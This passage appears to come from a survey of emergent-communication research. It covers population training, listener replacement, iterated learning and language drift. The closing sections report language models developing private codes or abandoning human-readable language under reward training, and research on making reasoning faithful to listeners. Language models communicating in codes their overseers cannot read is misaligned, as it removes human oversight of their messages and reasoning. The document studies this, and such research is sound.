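where m comes from speaker i and the sum covers the other listeners it meets. Michel and colleagues call the first term internal communication and the second mutual intelligibility. The first is the goal of an ordinary single pair. The second is high when speaker i's messages would mean the same thing if another speaker had sent them.

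Each part of the second term splits in the same way as the single-pair loss:

E[log πⱼ(x | m)] = −H(X | Mᵢ) − E[KL(πᵢ(· | m) ‖ πⱼ(· | m))].

H(X | Mᵢ) measures how ambiguous speaker i's messages are. The other part measures how differently speakers i and j use those messages. Standard training doesn't have this part, because its listeners learn to interpret both speakers.

In the two-object example, suppose speaker 1 uses messages 1 and 2, speaker 2 uses 3 and 4, and each listener guesses when it hears an unfamiliar message. Speaker 2 earns 0 with its own listener but −0.69 with listener 1. During training, speaker 2 sometimes tries other messages, and it may send message 1 for A. Its own listener then finds out the right answer and begins to learn that message too. Soon both listeners understand message 1, while only listener 2 understands message 3. Message 1 earns more on average, so speaker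 2 tends to use it more. In standard training, listener 1 would have learned message 3 too, and neither message would have an advantage.

Clashes also reduce the reward more. If speaker 2 uses message 1 for B and listener 1 assigns 99% probability to A, speaker 2 gets a reward of log 0.01, or −4.6. A shared listener would have learned to split the probability evenly between A and B, so the reward would be log 0.5, or −0.69.

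Listeners can still understand every speaker perfectly when the speakers send different messages for the same object. Suppose both speakers use two synonyms for A, but speaker 1 prefers one and speaker 2 prefers the other. Both listeners know both synonyms, so each understands both speakers.

Partitioning also has a drawback, because speakers and listeners no longer share the same objective. Each speaker is trained to be understood by every listener, while each listener is trained to understand only its own speaker. Theory does not guarantee that training will converge in such a game, but Michel and colleagues found that it reliably did in their experiments.

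### Strangers on a ring

To test whether agents could understand unfamiliar partners, Michel and colleagues arranged 20 speaker–listener pairs in a ring. Each speaker played only with its own listener and those of its two neighbours, so 17 of the 20 listeners never heard it during training. The researchers used ImageNet photographs and a world of 10,000 objects, each with four attributes that could take ten values. They tested the agents on images and objects that were not in the training set. Average accuracy was:

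| Data and partners | Standard training | Partitioned training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, training partners | 97.1% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet, new partners | 5.4% | 96.2% |
| Attributes, training partners | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Attributes, new partners | 7.8% | 40.4% |

On the photographs, partitioned training almost removed the accuracy gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. Accuracy with new partners was much lower on the attribute data, with a standard deviation of 29 points across pairs. Distance around the ring explains part of the variation on ImageNet. Accuracy fell sharply beyond the immediate neighbours with standard training, but gradually with partitioned training, to about 95% for agents on opposite sides of the ring.

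The two training methods also differed in how accuracy on ImageNet changed over time. Under standard training, pairs that never played together did better at first, but after about ten passes through the data their accuracy began to fall while that of training partners stayed high. In partitioned populations, accuracy between training partners reached about 99% after some 20 passes. Accuracy between distant agents then rose quickly and was still rising slowly after 150 passes.

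Stopping at the wrong time does not explain the poor results of standard training. The researchers tested the version of each population with the highest average validation accuracy, and that average included pairs that had never trained together. The selection would therefore have favored an earlier version with much higher accuracy on those pairs.

Speakers also sent more similar messages after partitioned training, though the difference was much smaller than the difference in accuracy. Language similarity, which is 1 when messages are identical, was:

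| Data and speakers | Standard training | Partitioned training |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, neighbours | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet, others | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Attributes, neighbours | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Attributes, others | 0.23 | 0.31 |

Similarity again predicted understanding poorly. On the attribute data, neighbours in the standard population had a similarity of 0.28 and understood each other almost perfectly. Strangers in the partitioned population were slightly more similar, at 0.31, but succeeded only 40% of the time. A listener can learn a speaker's unfamiliar messages by training with that speaker, whereas a stranger has to rely on what its own speaker taught it.

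A chain of neighbours connected every agent on the ring, so the new partners were not complete outsiders. Two separately trained populations have no such connection, and partitioned training does not push them towards the same arbitrary symbols. These results therefore provide little evidence about communication between separate communities.

### More neighbours

A ring in which everyone has only two neighbours is an extreme case. Michel and colleagues repeated the attribute experiment with four and six neighbours. Accuracy with new partners was:

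| Neighbours | Standard training | Partitioned training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 7.8% | 40.4% | 32.6 points |
| Four | 79.7% | 99.7% | 20.0 points |
| Six | 98.1% | 99.9% | 1.8 points |

Partitioned training did better in every case, but with six neighbours there was almost no gap to close. Whether an experimenter needs it for mutual understanding therefore depends on how few neighbours each agent has. Adding links gives each agent more partners and also reduces the number of steps between agents on opposite sides of the ring, and the experiment cannot separate these two effects. The longest distance falls from ten steps with two neighbours to five with four neighbours and four with six.

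Under standard training, listeners with six neighbours understood almost everything that unfamiliar speakers said. The theory does not explain this improvement, because fully adapted listeners can learn separate codes at any density. Real listeners learn gradually, though, and one that hears seven speakers has more to learn than one that hears three. A message that several speakers already share is probably easier to learn, so it earns higher rewards sooner. Michel and colleagues allow for such effects, since their result describes the end of training and assumes that listeners have enough capacity to reach the best possible solution.

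The same assumption may explain why their analysis fits populations of identical agents better than the mixed populations of Rita and colleagues, whose slow listeners stay far from the posterior for much of training.

The accuracy figures come from three runs for each setting. Their standard deviations measure variation between speaker-listener pairs, and pairs from the same population are not independent. With three runs, a jump from 5% to 96% is convincing, but a difference of one or two percentage points is not.

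### Population size and compositional codes

To study the structure of the languages, Michel and colleagues used the attribute data and populations of 2 to 25 pairs, in which every speaker played with every listener. With standard training, topographic similarity, the usual measure of compositionality, was higher than for a single pair but hardly changed with population size. It was about 0.30 with both 3 and 20 pairs. With partitioned training, it rose as populations grew and was about 0.10 higher with 20 pairs than with 5.

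The researchers then tested how much listeners could learn from other speakers before the benefit disappeared. In populations of ten pairs, they varied the weight α of standard training from 0 (fully partitioned) to 1 (fully standard). With α at 0.1, a listener gets 91% of its training from its own speaker and 1% from each of the other nine. Topographic similarity had already fallen at this point and kept falling as α rose, until it reached the level of standard training. Accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

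The posterior helps explain why even a little contact matters. If only one speaker uses a certain message for A, a listener that hears it once in a hundred exchanges can still learn that it always means A. At the theoretical optimum, even a tiny α would therefore remove the pressure to share a code. The observed decline was gradual, probably because real listeners are slow to learn messages they seldom hear.

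The other experiment kept every listener with its own speaker and changed how often speakers earned rewards from other listeners. A weight β of 0.5 gives ordinary partitioned training, while β = 0 leaves ten isolated pairs. The share of games in the third column follows from the researchers' sampling rule:

| β | Chance of drawing a speaker's own listener, relative to any one other listener | Share of games with other listeners | Topographic similarity |
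|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always its own | 0% | 0.256 |
| 0.001 | 999 times as high | 0.9% | 0.227 |
| 0.01 | 99 times as high | 8.3% | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 9 times as high | 50% | 0.372 |
| 0.5 | Equal | 90% | 0.381 |

Playing only one game in twelve with other listeners produced more than half the gain. Michel and colleagues think this is because a speaker first learns to communicate with its own listener. Once it does that well, it has little left to gain from that listener, and most of the remaining pressure comes from listeners who do not yet understand it. The training curves support this, since mutual understanding eventually improved for all but the smallest values of β. The drop at β = 0.001 is probably chance, which suggests that differences of about 0.03 mean little.

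In these experiments, the codes became less compositional when listeners got 9% of their training from other speakers, but more compositional when speakers played 8% of their games with other listeners. Playing with listeners it has not trained therefore seems to help a speaker, as long as those listeners do not learn its private habits.

The size effect probably depends more on the number of different listeners, each with its own speaker, than on how often a speaker meets them. In the second experiment's populations of ten pairs, raising the share of games a speaker played with listeners other than its own from 50% to 90% increased topographic similarity by only 0.009. Going from five pairs to twenty raised that share from 80% to 95%, but increased topographic similarity by 0.10.

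It is less clear why mutual intelligibility should lead to compositionality. Ten speakers who shared one holistic code, with an unrelated message for every object, would achieve the goal of partitioned training perfectly, so the preference for structure must come from how the agents learn. Perhaps regular codes are easier to understand when they only partly match. If two speakers both use one symbol for red but differ in how they describe shape, each listener can still recover the colour from the other speaker's message, and the speaker earns a partial reward. Two different holistic codes don't allow this partial understanding. Michel and colleagues did not test this explanation.

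The results on structure all come from the artificial attribute data, and even the partitioned populations of ten pairs reached a topographic similarity of only 0.38. A gain of this size may not require a population. In earlier experiments by Rita and colleagues, which used a different game, restarting the listener in a single pair raised the score by more.

The experiments also do not show that more compositional codes work better for new objects. Under standard training, agents in the attribute game already described almost all the test objects correctly to their training partners, which left little room for improvement. The benefits Michel and colleagues demonstrated are a more regular code and better communication with new partners.

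### Isolated listeners or agents with two roles

Researchers disagree about whether partitioned training makes agents more like people. Galke and Raviv say it restores the effect of group size by linking speaking and understanding within an agent. Toquebiau and colleagues classify the same experiment as one in which agents can only speak or only listen.

A speaker and its listener are nominally one agent, but they share no weights, and the speaker never learns from messages its listener hears from other speakers. The only link between them is that the speaker teaches the listener. The experiments are therefore better evidence for limiting what listeners learn from other speakers than for having each agent play both roles.

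Lian and colleagues object to partitioned training because people keep learning when they listen to someone new. A listener trained this way keeps the same weights however many times it hears another speaker, whereas a person would begin to pick up that speaker's habits. In Lian and colleagues' design, agents learn from everyone and rely on self-play to keep understanding their own messages.

Self-play, like the internal communication term, rewards an agent for understanding itself. But these listeners also adapt to other speakers, which partitioned training prevents, and larger groups still developed less redundant languages. Because the agents had already learned a language, they avoided the problem of ten speakers each inventing a different vocabulary.

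The two-role agents of Toquebiau and colleagues are a clearer test, because they started with random weights and learned from every speaker they met. In the colour game, pairs of these agents chose the same symbol in 93.2% of cases, and in 76.5% when they trained without imitation.

Agents can therefore develop a shared code without isolated listeners. The proof by Michel and colleagues still applies to what these agents learn as listeners, but their shared networks carry that learning into what they say. Because these agents sent only one symbol at a time, the experiment could not test whether sharing networks also makes the languages of larger populations more compositional.

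Kim found another exception in the 2026 drawing experiments, where listeners also learned from everyone in their group. As groups grew and their members did better with strangers, drawings became less alike within each group but more alike between groups. Listeners could apparently handle a lot of variety as long as the drawings resembled what they stood for.

The amount of training in Kim's experiment also suggests that listeners did not learn each partner's style separately. A group of 64 has 4,096 possible speaker-listener pairings if agents can play with themselves, 16 times as many as a group of 16. But the number of training steps needed to reach the target accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Each agent therefore needed about the same amount of practice whatever the group's size. If every speaker had used an unrelated code, each listener in the larger group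 would have had four times as many codes to learn.

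## Replacing listeners over time instead of adding more

In partitioned training, a speaker earns rewards from many listeners that never learn its private conventions. A simpler way to get such listeners is to replace a speaker's only listener from time to time. Each new listener starts with random weights, so it has not learned the conventions the speaker developed with the previous one, and the speaker has to teach its language from the beginning.

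Suppose a listener is right 20% of the time until it has learned a language and 97% afterwards. If the listener is replaced after 6,000 rounds, its average success rate is 84% with a language that takes 1,000 rounds to learn and 59% with one that takes 3,000. If it stays for 300,000 rounds, the difference is only half a percentage point, so a fixed pair gains little from a language that is easier to learn.

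However, each training update depends on how well the current messages worked, not on the total reward over a listener's lifetime. Any pressure towards a language that is easy to learn therefore has to come from which messages succeed while the listener is still learning.

### Fifty listeners in a row

Li and Bowling tested this idea in 2019 with 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes. The speaker sent two letters from an alphabet of eight, and the listener chose among five candidates.

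They first tested whether new listeners learn regular languages faster. They built an artificial language with one letter for colour and one for shape, then made 100 irregular versions by shuffling its messages among the objects, which lowered topographic similarity from 1 to 0.13 on average. New listeners learned the regular language much faster. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) found the same advantage in languages that agents had invented, even when the new learners had a different architecture from the original agents.

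In the main experiment, one speaker trained with 50 listeners in succession, for 6,000 iterations each, while another kept the same listener for all 300,000 iterations. Li and Bowling ran each version 1,000 times. Both kinds of speaker reached about 97% success, but topographic similarity rose to 0.59 with replacement and fell to 0.51 without it. In the ease-of-teaching test, new listeners learn from a frozen speaker. As training went on, the languages became easier to learn with replacement and harder without it.

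Part of the gap between 0.59 and 0.51 therefore comes from fixed pairs getting worse. In one comparison, the topographic similarity of fixed pairs fell from 0.54 to 0.52 while their success rate hardly changed. Stopping such a pair's training early would probably have preserved some structure without replacing the listener.

One of the better languages from the runs with replacement scored 0.97. Its messages included "bc" for a black circle, "bg" for a black square, "hc" for a blue circle and "hg" for a blue square. The only irregular message was "ga" for a yellow circle, instead of "gc". The most structured language from a fixed pair scored 0.83 and used "gh" for both green and pink triangles. Most runs with replacement produced much less structured languages than the first example, and their average score was 0.59.

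The same trends appeared in a world of 512 objects with three attributes, where each listener stayed for 15,000 iterations. Li and Bowling did not test the agents on objects left out of training, so these results concern structure and teachability but not generalisation.

### One, two or ten listeners at a time

Li and Bowling expected a population of listeners with different amounts of experience to strengthen the effect. They also thought a larger group would make each replacement less disruptive. To test this, they trained one speaker with one, two or ten listeners at a time. The speaker sent each message to all of them and received their average reward.

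Each listener still lasted 6,000 iterations. In the staggered version, the program spread the replacements out evenly, so a new listener arrived every 3,000 iterations in a group of two and every 600 in a group of ten. In another version, the program replaced the whole group at once every 6,000 iterations. The final topographic similarities were:

| Listeners at a time | No replacement | Staggered | All at once |
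|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10 | Slight rise during training | About 0.56 | 0.59 |

With a single listener, the staggered and all-at-once schedules are the same.

The effect of group size depended on the replacement schedule. Without replacement, larger groups produced slightly more structured and teachable languages. With staggered replacement, larger groups did worse. When the whole group was replaced at once, size barely affected structure and did not make the languages easier to teach. Replacement had a larger effect than size. Periodically replacing a single listener raised topographic similarity by 0.08, while adding a second permanent listener raised it by 0.02.

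The teaching test gave a similar ranking. Among the staggered runs, those with one listener at a time produced the languages that were easiest to learn, followed by those with two listeners and then ten. Languages from fixed pairs were the hardest to learn. In groups of ten, replacing all the listeners at once produced languages that were easier to learn than staggering the replacements did. In groups of two, new listeners did slightly better at first with languages from the all-at-once runs, but after about 200 iterations they did better with languages from the staggered runs.

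The total number of partners cannot explain these results. Over 300,000 iterations, a speaker with one listener at a time taught 50 beginners, while a speaker with a staggered group of ten taught about 500 and ended up with a less structured language. The differences are small, but with 1,000 runs per version they are unlikely to be due to chance. Each run had only one speaker, so the experiment did not test whether replacing listeners helps several speakers agree.

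### Why sudden change seems to help

Li and Bowling's explanation is that a new listener changes the speaker's objective less when there are many other listeners. Experienced listeners were right about 90% of the time, and a new listener guessing among five candidates is right 20% of the time. The average success rate just after replacing one listener should therefore be 20% with one listener, 55% with two and 83% with ten. The measured rates were 20%, about 55% and about 82%.

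The drop matters because of the entropy bonus, which rewards a speaker for varying its messages. The speaker's weights change in the direction

R · ∇ log π(m | x) + 0.1 · ∇H,

where R is the reward and H is the entropy of the speaker's choices. If the only listener is guessing, R averages 0.2 whatever the speaker sends. The first term then cancels out on average, and the entropy bonus pushes the speaker towards more varied messages. This loosens the old convention. As the new listener begins to learn, the speaker earns more for the messages that the listener picks up first.

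In a staggered group of ten, nine listeners still understand the old messages after a replacement, so the speaker loses reward if it tries something else. The measurements fit this account. The speaker's entropy jumped after each replacement in staggered groups of one and two, but not in groups of ten. When all the listeners changed at once, it jumped in groups of any size.

This evidence does not show that entropy is the cause, because Li and Bowling did not periodically raise entropy while keeping the same listener. The effect also depends on the size of the bonus. With a weight of 0.05, the speaker explored too little for new listeners to have a visible effect, so they chose 0.1. New listeners may also favour regular languages more directly, as slow listeners do in mixed populations.

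In *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) treat resets in emergent-language games as one case of a more general method they call "forget-and-relearn". Forgetting removes undesirable information from a network, and relearning strengthens features that remain useful under different conditions. The paper also applies this method to image classification, which has no speaker or listener. On this view, replacing a listener works by making agents relearn, which does not require a population.

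### Replacing the speaker as well

In Li and Bowling's experiments, the speaker kept its weights throughout and only the listeners were new. In iterated learning, a method from research on the evolution of human language, each generation learns its language from the output of the previous one. In 2020, Ren and colleagues adapted this to neural networks. Their version is a chain of generations with one speaker and one listener in each:

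1. The program gives both agents new random weights.
2. The new speaker trains briefly on examples of objects and messages from the previous speaker.
3. The new listener plays with this speaker for a while, and only the listener learns.
4. The two play the game together, and both learn from the rewards.
5. The speaker describes the objects, and its messages become the examples for the next generation.

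The second step makes the language more regular only if it is short. A network that learns an irregular language tends to pick up the regular parts first, so partway through training its messages are more regular than the examples it was trained on. If training continues, it memorises the exceptions too. Stopping early passes on a slightly more regular language, and the improvement accumulates over generations.

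The game in the fourth step is also necessary because repeated copying alone could favour the easiest language to learn, which uses the same message for everything. Playing the game removes ambiguous messages because they lead to wrong answers. Ren and colleagues assume that the game does not favour regular languages over irregular ones, so they attribute the gain in structure to the learning steps.

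They tested the method on 64 objects with two attributes, and also tried restarting only one of the agents. Accuracy at the end of training was:

| Agent restarted | Training objects | 8 objects left out | 32 objects left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.6% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Listener only | 94.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Speaker only | 97.6% | 59.8% | 21.0% |
| Both | 98.6% | 84.7% | 55.8% |

The first column comes from the runs with eight objects left out.

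Restarting both agents helped far more than restarting only one. Restarting only the listener led to higher topographic similarity than never restarting either agent, but it did not help with unseen objects. This version is the closest to Li and Bowling's, so their more structured languages may not have generalised any better. But replacing listeners on a different schedule can help with new objects, as the single-pair experiments showed by re-initialising the listener after every speaker update. In Ren and colleagues' version, the new listener trains with the speaker for the rest of the generation, which may give it time to overfit.

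Across runs with different amounts of training in the second and third steps, topographic similarity and accuracy on unseen objects had a correlation of 0.928. Chaabouni and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between compositionality and generalisation. The results may differ because agents in a large enough world learn to describe new combinations whether or not their language is compositional, whereas agents in a world of 64 objects have few examples to learn from. Ren and colleagues also included schedules they expected to work badly, and the low scores of these schedules on both measures strengthen the correlation.

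Iterated learning produces structure with some kinds of input but not others. In *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning* (2019), agents described how many objects of two kinds they saw. Highly compositional languages came to dominate over the generations when the input was an image or a format called "Concatenation", but they did not develop with a format called "Bag".

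Toquebiau and colleagues note that neural iterated learning focuses on transmission between successive generations of one agent. Such a chain has no population size to vary.

### Replacing members of a group

Cogswell and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2019 by periodically replacing agents in a population. Newcomers had to learn the language from agents who already knew it, without a separate copying step. *Emergent Communication in Aging Populations* (Dziewoński, 2025), a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, reports that this made agents better at describing new combinations than agents in populations without turnover. The comparison supports replacement as the cause of the improvement, but it does not show that a larger population would improve more.

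A later experiment suggests that replacing listeners can improve structure without improving accuracy. In Kaszyński's bouncing-ball game, periodically restarting all three listeners made runs with two speakers compositional more often, but accuracy on new combinations of friction and elasticity averaged 76.7% with restarts and 77.7% without them. Kaszyński's comparison of training methods lists 79.3% for restarts, but that figure averages only the compositional runs. The experiment did not test restarts with a single listener, so it is unclear whether having three made a difference.

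### What replacement costs

Replacing listeners takes little computation per step because only one speaker and one listener train at a time, whereas a group of ten listeners needs ten listener updates for every speaker update. But the full run takes much longer than training a pair only until it communicates well. Li and Bowling's agents reached high success within about 6,000 iterations, while the runs with replacement lasted 50 times as long and raised topographic similarity by less than 0.1.

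Each replacement also temporarily destroys the pair's ability to communicate. With one listener, success fell to chance and took up to 6,000 iterations to rise above 85% again. If the aim is a good speaker, the disruption matters only during training, because an experimenter can freeze the final speaker and train one last listener. It matters more in a group that has to keep communicating while its members change. Staggering the replacements protects the group from sudden failures, but in Li and Bowling's experiments it also removed much of the benefit.

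When speakers are replaced too, the language can drift until distant generations no longer understand each other. Dziewoński studied this with agents that both speak and listen. Communication between generations got worse at every population size and rate of turnover, but more slowly in small populations and with slow turnover. Agents did best when they learned quickly while young and slowly when old. If all agents learned slowly, newcomers could not pick up the language in time, and if all learned quickly, the language changed too fast for stable conventions to form.

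The schedule also needs tuning. In Ren and colleagues' chain, topographic similarity over the last ten of 80 generations depended on how long each new speaker trained on its predecessor's messages:

| Rounds of copying | Success in the game | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.3% | 0.203 |
| 400 | 92.8% | 0.836 |
| 1,500 | 96.1% | 0.935 |
| 3,000 | 95.6% | 0.929 |
| 8,000 | 94.9% | 0.837 |

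With only 100 rounds, each generation inherited almost nothing. About 1,200 to 5,000 rounds gave a similarity of roughly 0.9, so the method works with a fairly wide range of schedules in this small world. The number of generations also matters. In Kaszyński's game, only 40% of runs were compositional after 200 passes through the data, and 54% were after 400.

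## Populations used to keep messages in human language

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and had to invent a code. An agent that will work with people usually first learns English or another human language, and may then train for reward with other agents. This later training can make its messages diverge from that language, which researchers call language drift. Changing partners might prevent drift if all the partners start with the same human language, because a private meaning that two agents develop would fail with the others.

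### How English words acquire private meanings

Suppose two agents that already use English play a game with pairs of photographs. In one pair, both photographs show a dry dog on a lawn, but one is darker. The speaker describes the darker one as "a wet dog", the listener happens to pick it, and both earn a reward. Later the speaker describes a dark photograph of a bus as "a wet bus", and the listener is right again. After many such rounds, the agents use "wet" to mean dark. A person who took the listener's place would misunderstand the messages, even though each one is a correct English phrase.

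Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift, messages stop being grammatical. In semantic drift, the words no longer fit the picture, as when one of their speakers used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, a message can be fluent and true, but the trained partner interprets it differently than a person would.

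To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. In one test, it chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both the target and the other picture. A person could only guess which was meant, but the listener that had trained with the speaker picked the right one. When reward training changed only how the speaker chose captions, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When it also changed how both agents processed images, the trained listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

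Drift can be much larger when the speaker writes its own sentences. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), one agent translated French into English and another translated that English into German. Both had already learned to translate before they were trained together to produce better German. The German's BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a text matches a human reference, rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38.

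### Three questioners or three answerers

*Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018) tested changing partners as a way to keep messages in human language. A questioner sees only the caption of a photograph, while an answerer sees the photograph too. After each of ten questions and answers, the questioner estimates a list of 4,096 numbers that describes the photograph. Both agents earn a reward equal to the reduction in the estimate's error.

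All the agents first trained separately on human conversations about photographs. The researchers then phased in reward training. At first, the agents copied human dialogue for nine of the ten exchanges and trained for reward on the last. The copied part shrank to nothing over ten passes through the data. One system had one questioner and one answerer, another had one questioner and three answerers, and a third had three questioners and one answerer. In the two larger systems, the program randomly picked one of the three for each batch of images to talk to the single agent in the other role.

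The researchers asked 61 people to rank dialogues about 102 images from best (1) to worst (4). The average ranks were:

| Quality | Human data only | One pair | One questioner, three answerers | Three questioners, one answerer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of questions | 1.97 | 3.57 | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| Grammar of questions | 2.16 | 3.67 | 2.24 | 1.91 |
| Relevance of answers | 2.09 | 3.77 | 2.28 | 1.84 |
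| Grammar of answers | 2.20 | 3.75 | 2.05 | 1.98 |

The single pair usually came last, while both groups did about as well as agents trained only on human data. Results were similar when the answerer had to rank 100 possible answers. The real human answer had an average rank of 5.3 after training on human data alone, 7.1 after reward training in a single pair, and about 5.5 in the groups.

The groups also kept the task performance gained from reward training. The researchers measured this by how close the questioner's estimate came to the right image compared with about 40,000 others. Over the ten exchanges, agents trained only on human data got worse, while all the reward-trained systems stayed stable. But none of them improved, so it is unclear how much the questions and answers added to the caption.

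Less reward training may explain some of the benefit. All three systems trained for the same time, so each of three alternating agents got about a third as much reward training and had less opportunity to drift. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agent without alternates trained as much as its counterpart in the single pair and still kept its English. The lone answerer's relevance rank, for example, was 1.84, compared with 3.77 in the single pair. Its partners had trained less, though, and may have stayed closer to English for that reason. A single pair with less reward training would have helped separate the two effects.

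The raters judged the dialogues but did not play the game. The experiment therefore shows that the groups' messages looked more like good English, but it did not test whether a person could use them to find the right image.

### Fifty pairs that train separately

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) asked when agents should learn from human data and when they should play for reward (*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*). Their "self-play" is between a speaker and a listener, not between an agent and its own copy. In one of their two games, agents used a made-up language to describe objects with six properties. In the other, agents used English captions to pick out one of ten photographs.

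Training agents on human data first worked better than letting them invent a code and then correcting it with the data. Suppose the agents learn the words for red and blue from the data. When they then play for reward, they only have to find unused words for green and yellow. Agents that play first may already use "red" to mean green. If they then learn from the data that "red" means red, they have one word for two colours. The researchers saw this kind of confusion in a small version of the object game.

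Returning repeatedly to the human data also helped in the photograph game. Each period of play usually made the agents worse at English, but the next period of supervised training more than made up for the loss. Alternating between the two worked much better than learning from the captions first and only playing afterwards.

In the population version, Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs separately, from different random starts and without changing partners, and then trained one new agent to imitate their combined behaviour. With either 1,000 or 10,000 captions, this agent understood English descriptions better than an agent from a single pair. Letting all 50 vote worked better still. The gain probably comes from averaging, since each pair fills the gaps in the human data differently and many of these differences cancel out.

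In a further test, variety among the teachers did not replace knowledge of which words people use. The researchers built 50 perfectly regular languages for the object game, each assigning the words differently, and trained an agent on all of them before teaching it the target language. That agent needed three times as many examples to reach 95% accuracy as one whose 50 teachers had started from examples of the target language.

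### A growing group of past partners

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argue that a fixed population gradually loses its variety because its members adapt to one another. They instead built a population from earlier versions of the agents. For listeners, the procedure works as follows:

1. A "meta-listener" trains with all the speakers in a store of past versions.
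2. The newest speaker trains for reward with the meta-listener.
3. The speaker trains again on human captions.
4. The program adds this speaker to the store and repeats the process.

A "meta-speaker" trains with past listeners in the same way. The store holds up to 200 agents of each kind, and once it is full the program keeps a random sample of all past versions.

The meta-listener learns to adapt quickly to whichever speaker it meets. If its weights are φ and its loss with speaker S is J_S, training lowers the sum over all stored speakers of

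J_S(φ − α∇J_S(φ)).

The expression in brackets gives the weights after one trial adjustment of size α to speaker S. Training therefore favours weights that work well after a small adjustment. It uses different images to make the adjustment and to measure the result.

The main game used 5,000 images with one human caption each, and ten candidates per round. Gupta and colleagues scored the speakers' English against human captions:

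| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Human captions only | 24.2 |
| Captions and reward, single pair | 26.1 |
| Captions and reward, fixed population with meta-learning | 25.4 |
| Captions and reward, population with resets | 28.4 |
| Captions and reward, growing store of past agents | 29.3 |

The fixed population did no better than the single pair. In the population with resets, the program periodically returned some agents to the weights they had after learning from captions. Each reset both introduced a new partner and restored human language, and the experiment does not separate these effects. The growing store of speakers may benefit in a similar way, because its first speaker has learned only from captions and later ones train on captions again before they join.

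The new method also outperformed the other methods when agents played with people, but two people playing together did better. For the test with human speakers, the researchers kept only descriptions that other people interpreted consistently and that resembled the original captions. The listener's score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle vague or unusual wording.

In a second game, speakers described English sentences in German. A model trained only on human translations scored 20.8 BLEU, and training with the growing store raised this to 25.2. But the original model reached 24.6 without further training when it sampled from its 40 most likely words instead of always choosing the most likely one. Much of the improvement in this game therefore did not require a population.

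### What comes from the human data

The agents in these experiments learn English from the human data. Agents that Gupta and colleagues trained for reward alone had a BLEU score of about 0. In a version of the game with only 2,000 captions, these agents identified more images than agents trained with the new method. Success in the game was therefore possible with messages that were useless to people.

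The population helps agents make better use of the same captions. Every entry in the table used the same 5,000 captions, but scores ranged from 24.2 to 29.3. The groups of agents in Agarwal and colleagues' work likewise kept roughly the quality they had already gained from human data.

Researchers can also limit drift without a population. In the translation game, Lee and colleagues added rewards for fluent English and for English that matched a picture of the scene. With a fluency model trained on image captions, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 26.24, almost its original level, and the German score rose from 24.51 to 27.86. Lazaridou and colleagues froze the part of the speaker that wrote captions and let reward training change only which caption it sent. People understood their best speaker 86% of the time, compared with 78% for a speaker trained only to write captions. Agarwal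 and colleagues did not compare changing partners with constraints like these, so it is unclear which works better.

### Evidence from language models

No published experiment appears to have trained several large language models together and tested whether changing partners prevents private codes. The direct evidence comes from experiments by Agarwal and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, who used small recurrent networks between 2018 and 2021. Recent work with language models covers only parts of the question.

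Models that train together for reward can still abandon human language. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a game in which crewmates discuss which of them is an imposter and then vote. When the constraint meant to keep their language natural was too weak, the models produced random text after a few iterations. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing, so only the imposter spoke and everyone voted against the speaker. Having several partners did not prevent this convention, because the partners all learned it at the same time.

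A model's language can drift even without a partner. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained small models to solve mathematics problems, rewarding only the final answer. They trained each model five times and tested how well the other four runs could predict an answer from part of one run's written reasoning. For two of the three models, runs trained for reward did worse at this than runs trained on human-written solutions, suggesting that each run had drifted in its own direction. The third model, which could solve many of the problems before training, showed the opposite pattern.

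Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach in theory. A constraint can still help in practice. Lee and colleagues' constrained translators produced better German than the unconstrained ones.

The closest test of several listeners rewards a model for reasoning that others can follow. Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, cut off a speaker's reasoning partway and had listener models finish it. The speaker earned more when they reached its own answer. The researchers measured how often the speaker acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer, using two sets of problems:

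| Listeners | Hint acknowledged, BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Hint acknowledged, ZebraLogicBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 67.3% |
| One, drawn at random from three models | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Three copies of the speaker's model | 57.3% | 68.0% |
| Three different models | 59.3% | 70.1% |

Training with three different models as listeners worked best, though the differences were small. It also slightly raised the average automatic rating of how readable the reasoning was, from 93.2 to 94.1. But only the speaker learned, so the experiment does not show whether varied listeners prevent private codes when both sides can adapt.

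A new partner may also learn the private code instead of bringing the others back to English. In *GlossoGen* (2026), Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues had pairs of language models treat a fictional alien under a tight limit on message length. One model saw the symptoms and the other had the instructions. The models' weights stayed fixed, but between rounds they developed codes such as "@L12gA", which meant sounding a gentle tone near all six of the alien's faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

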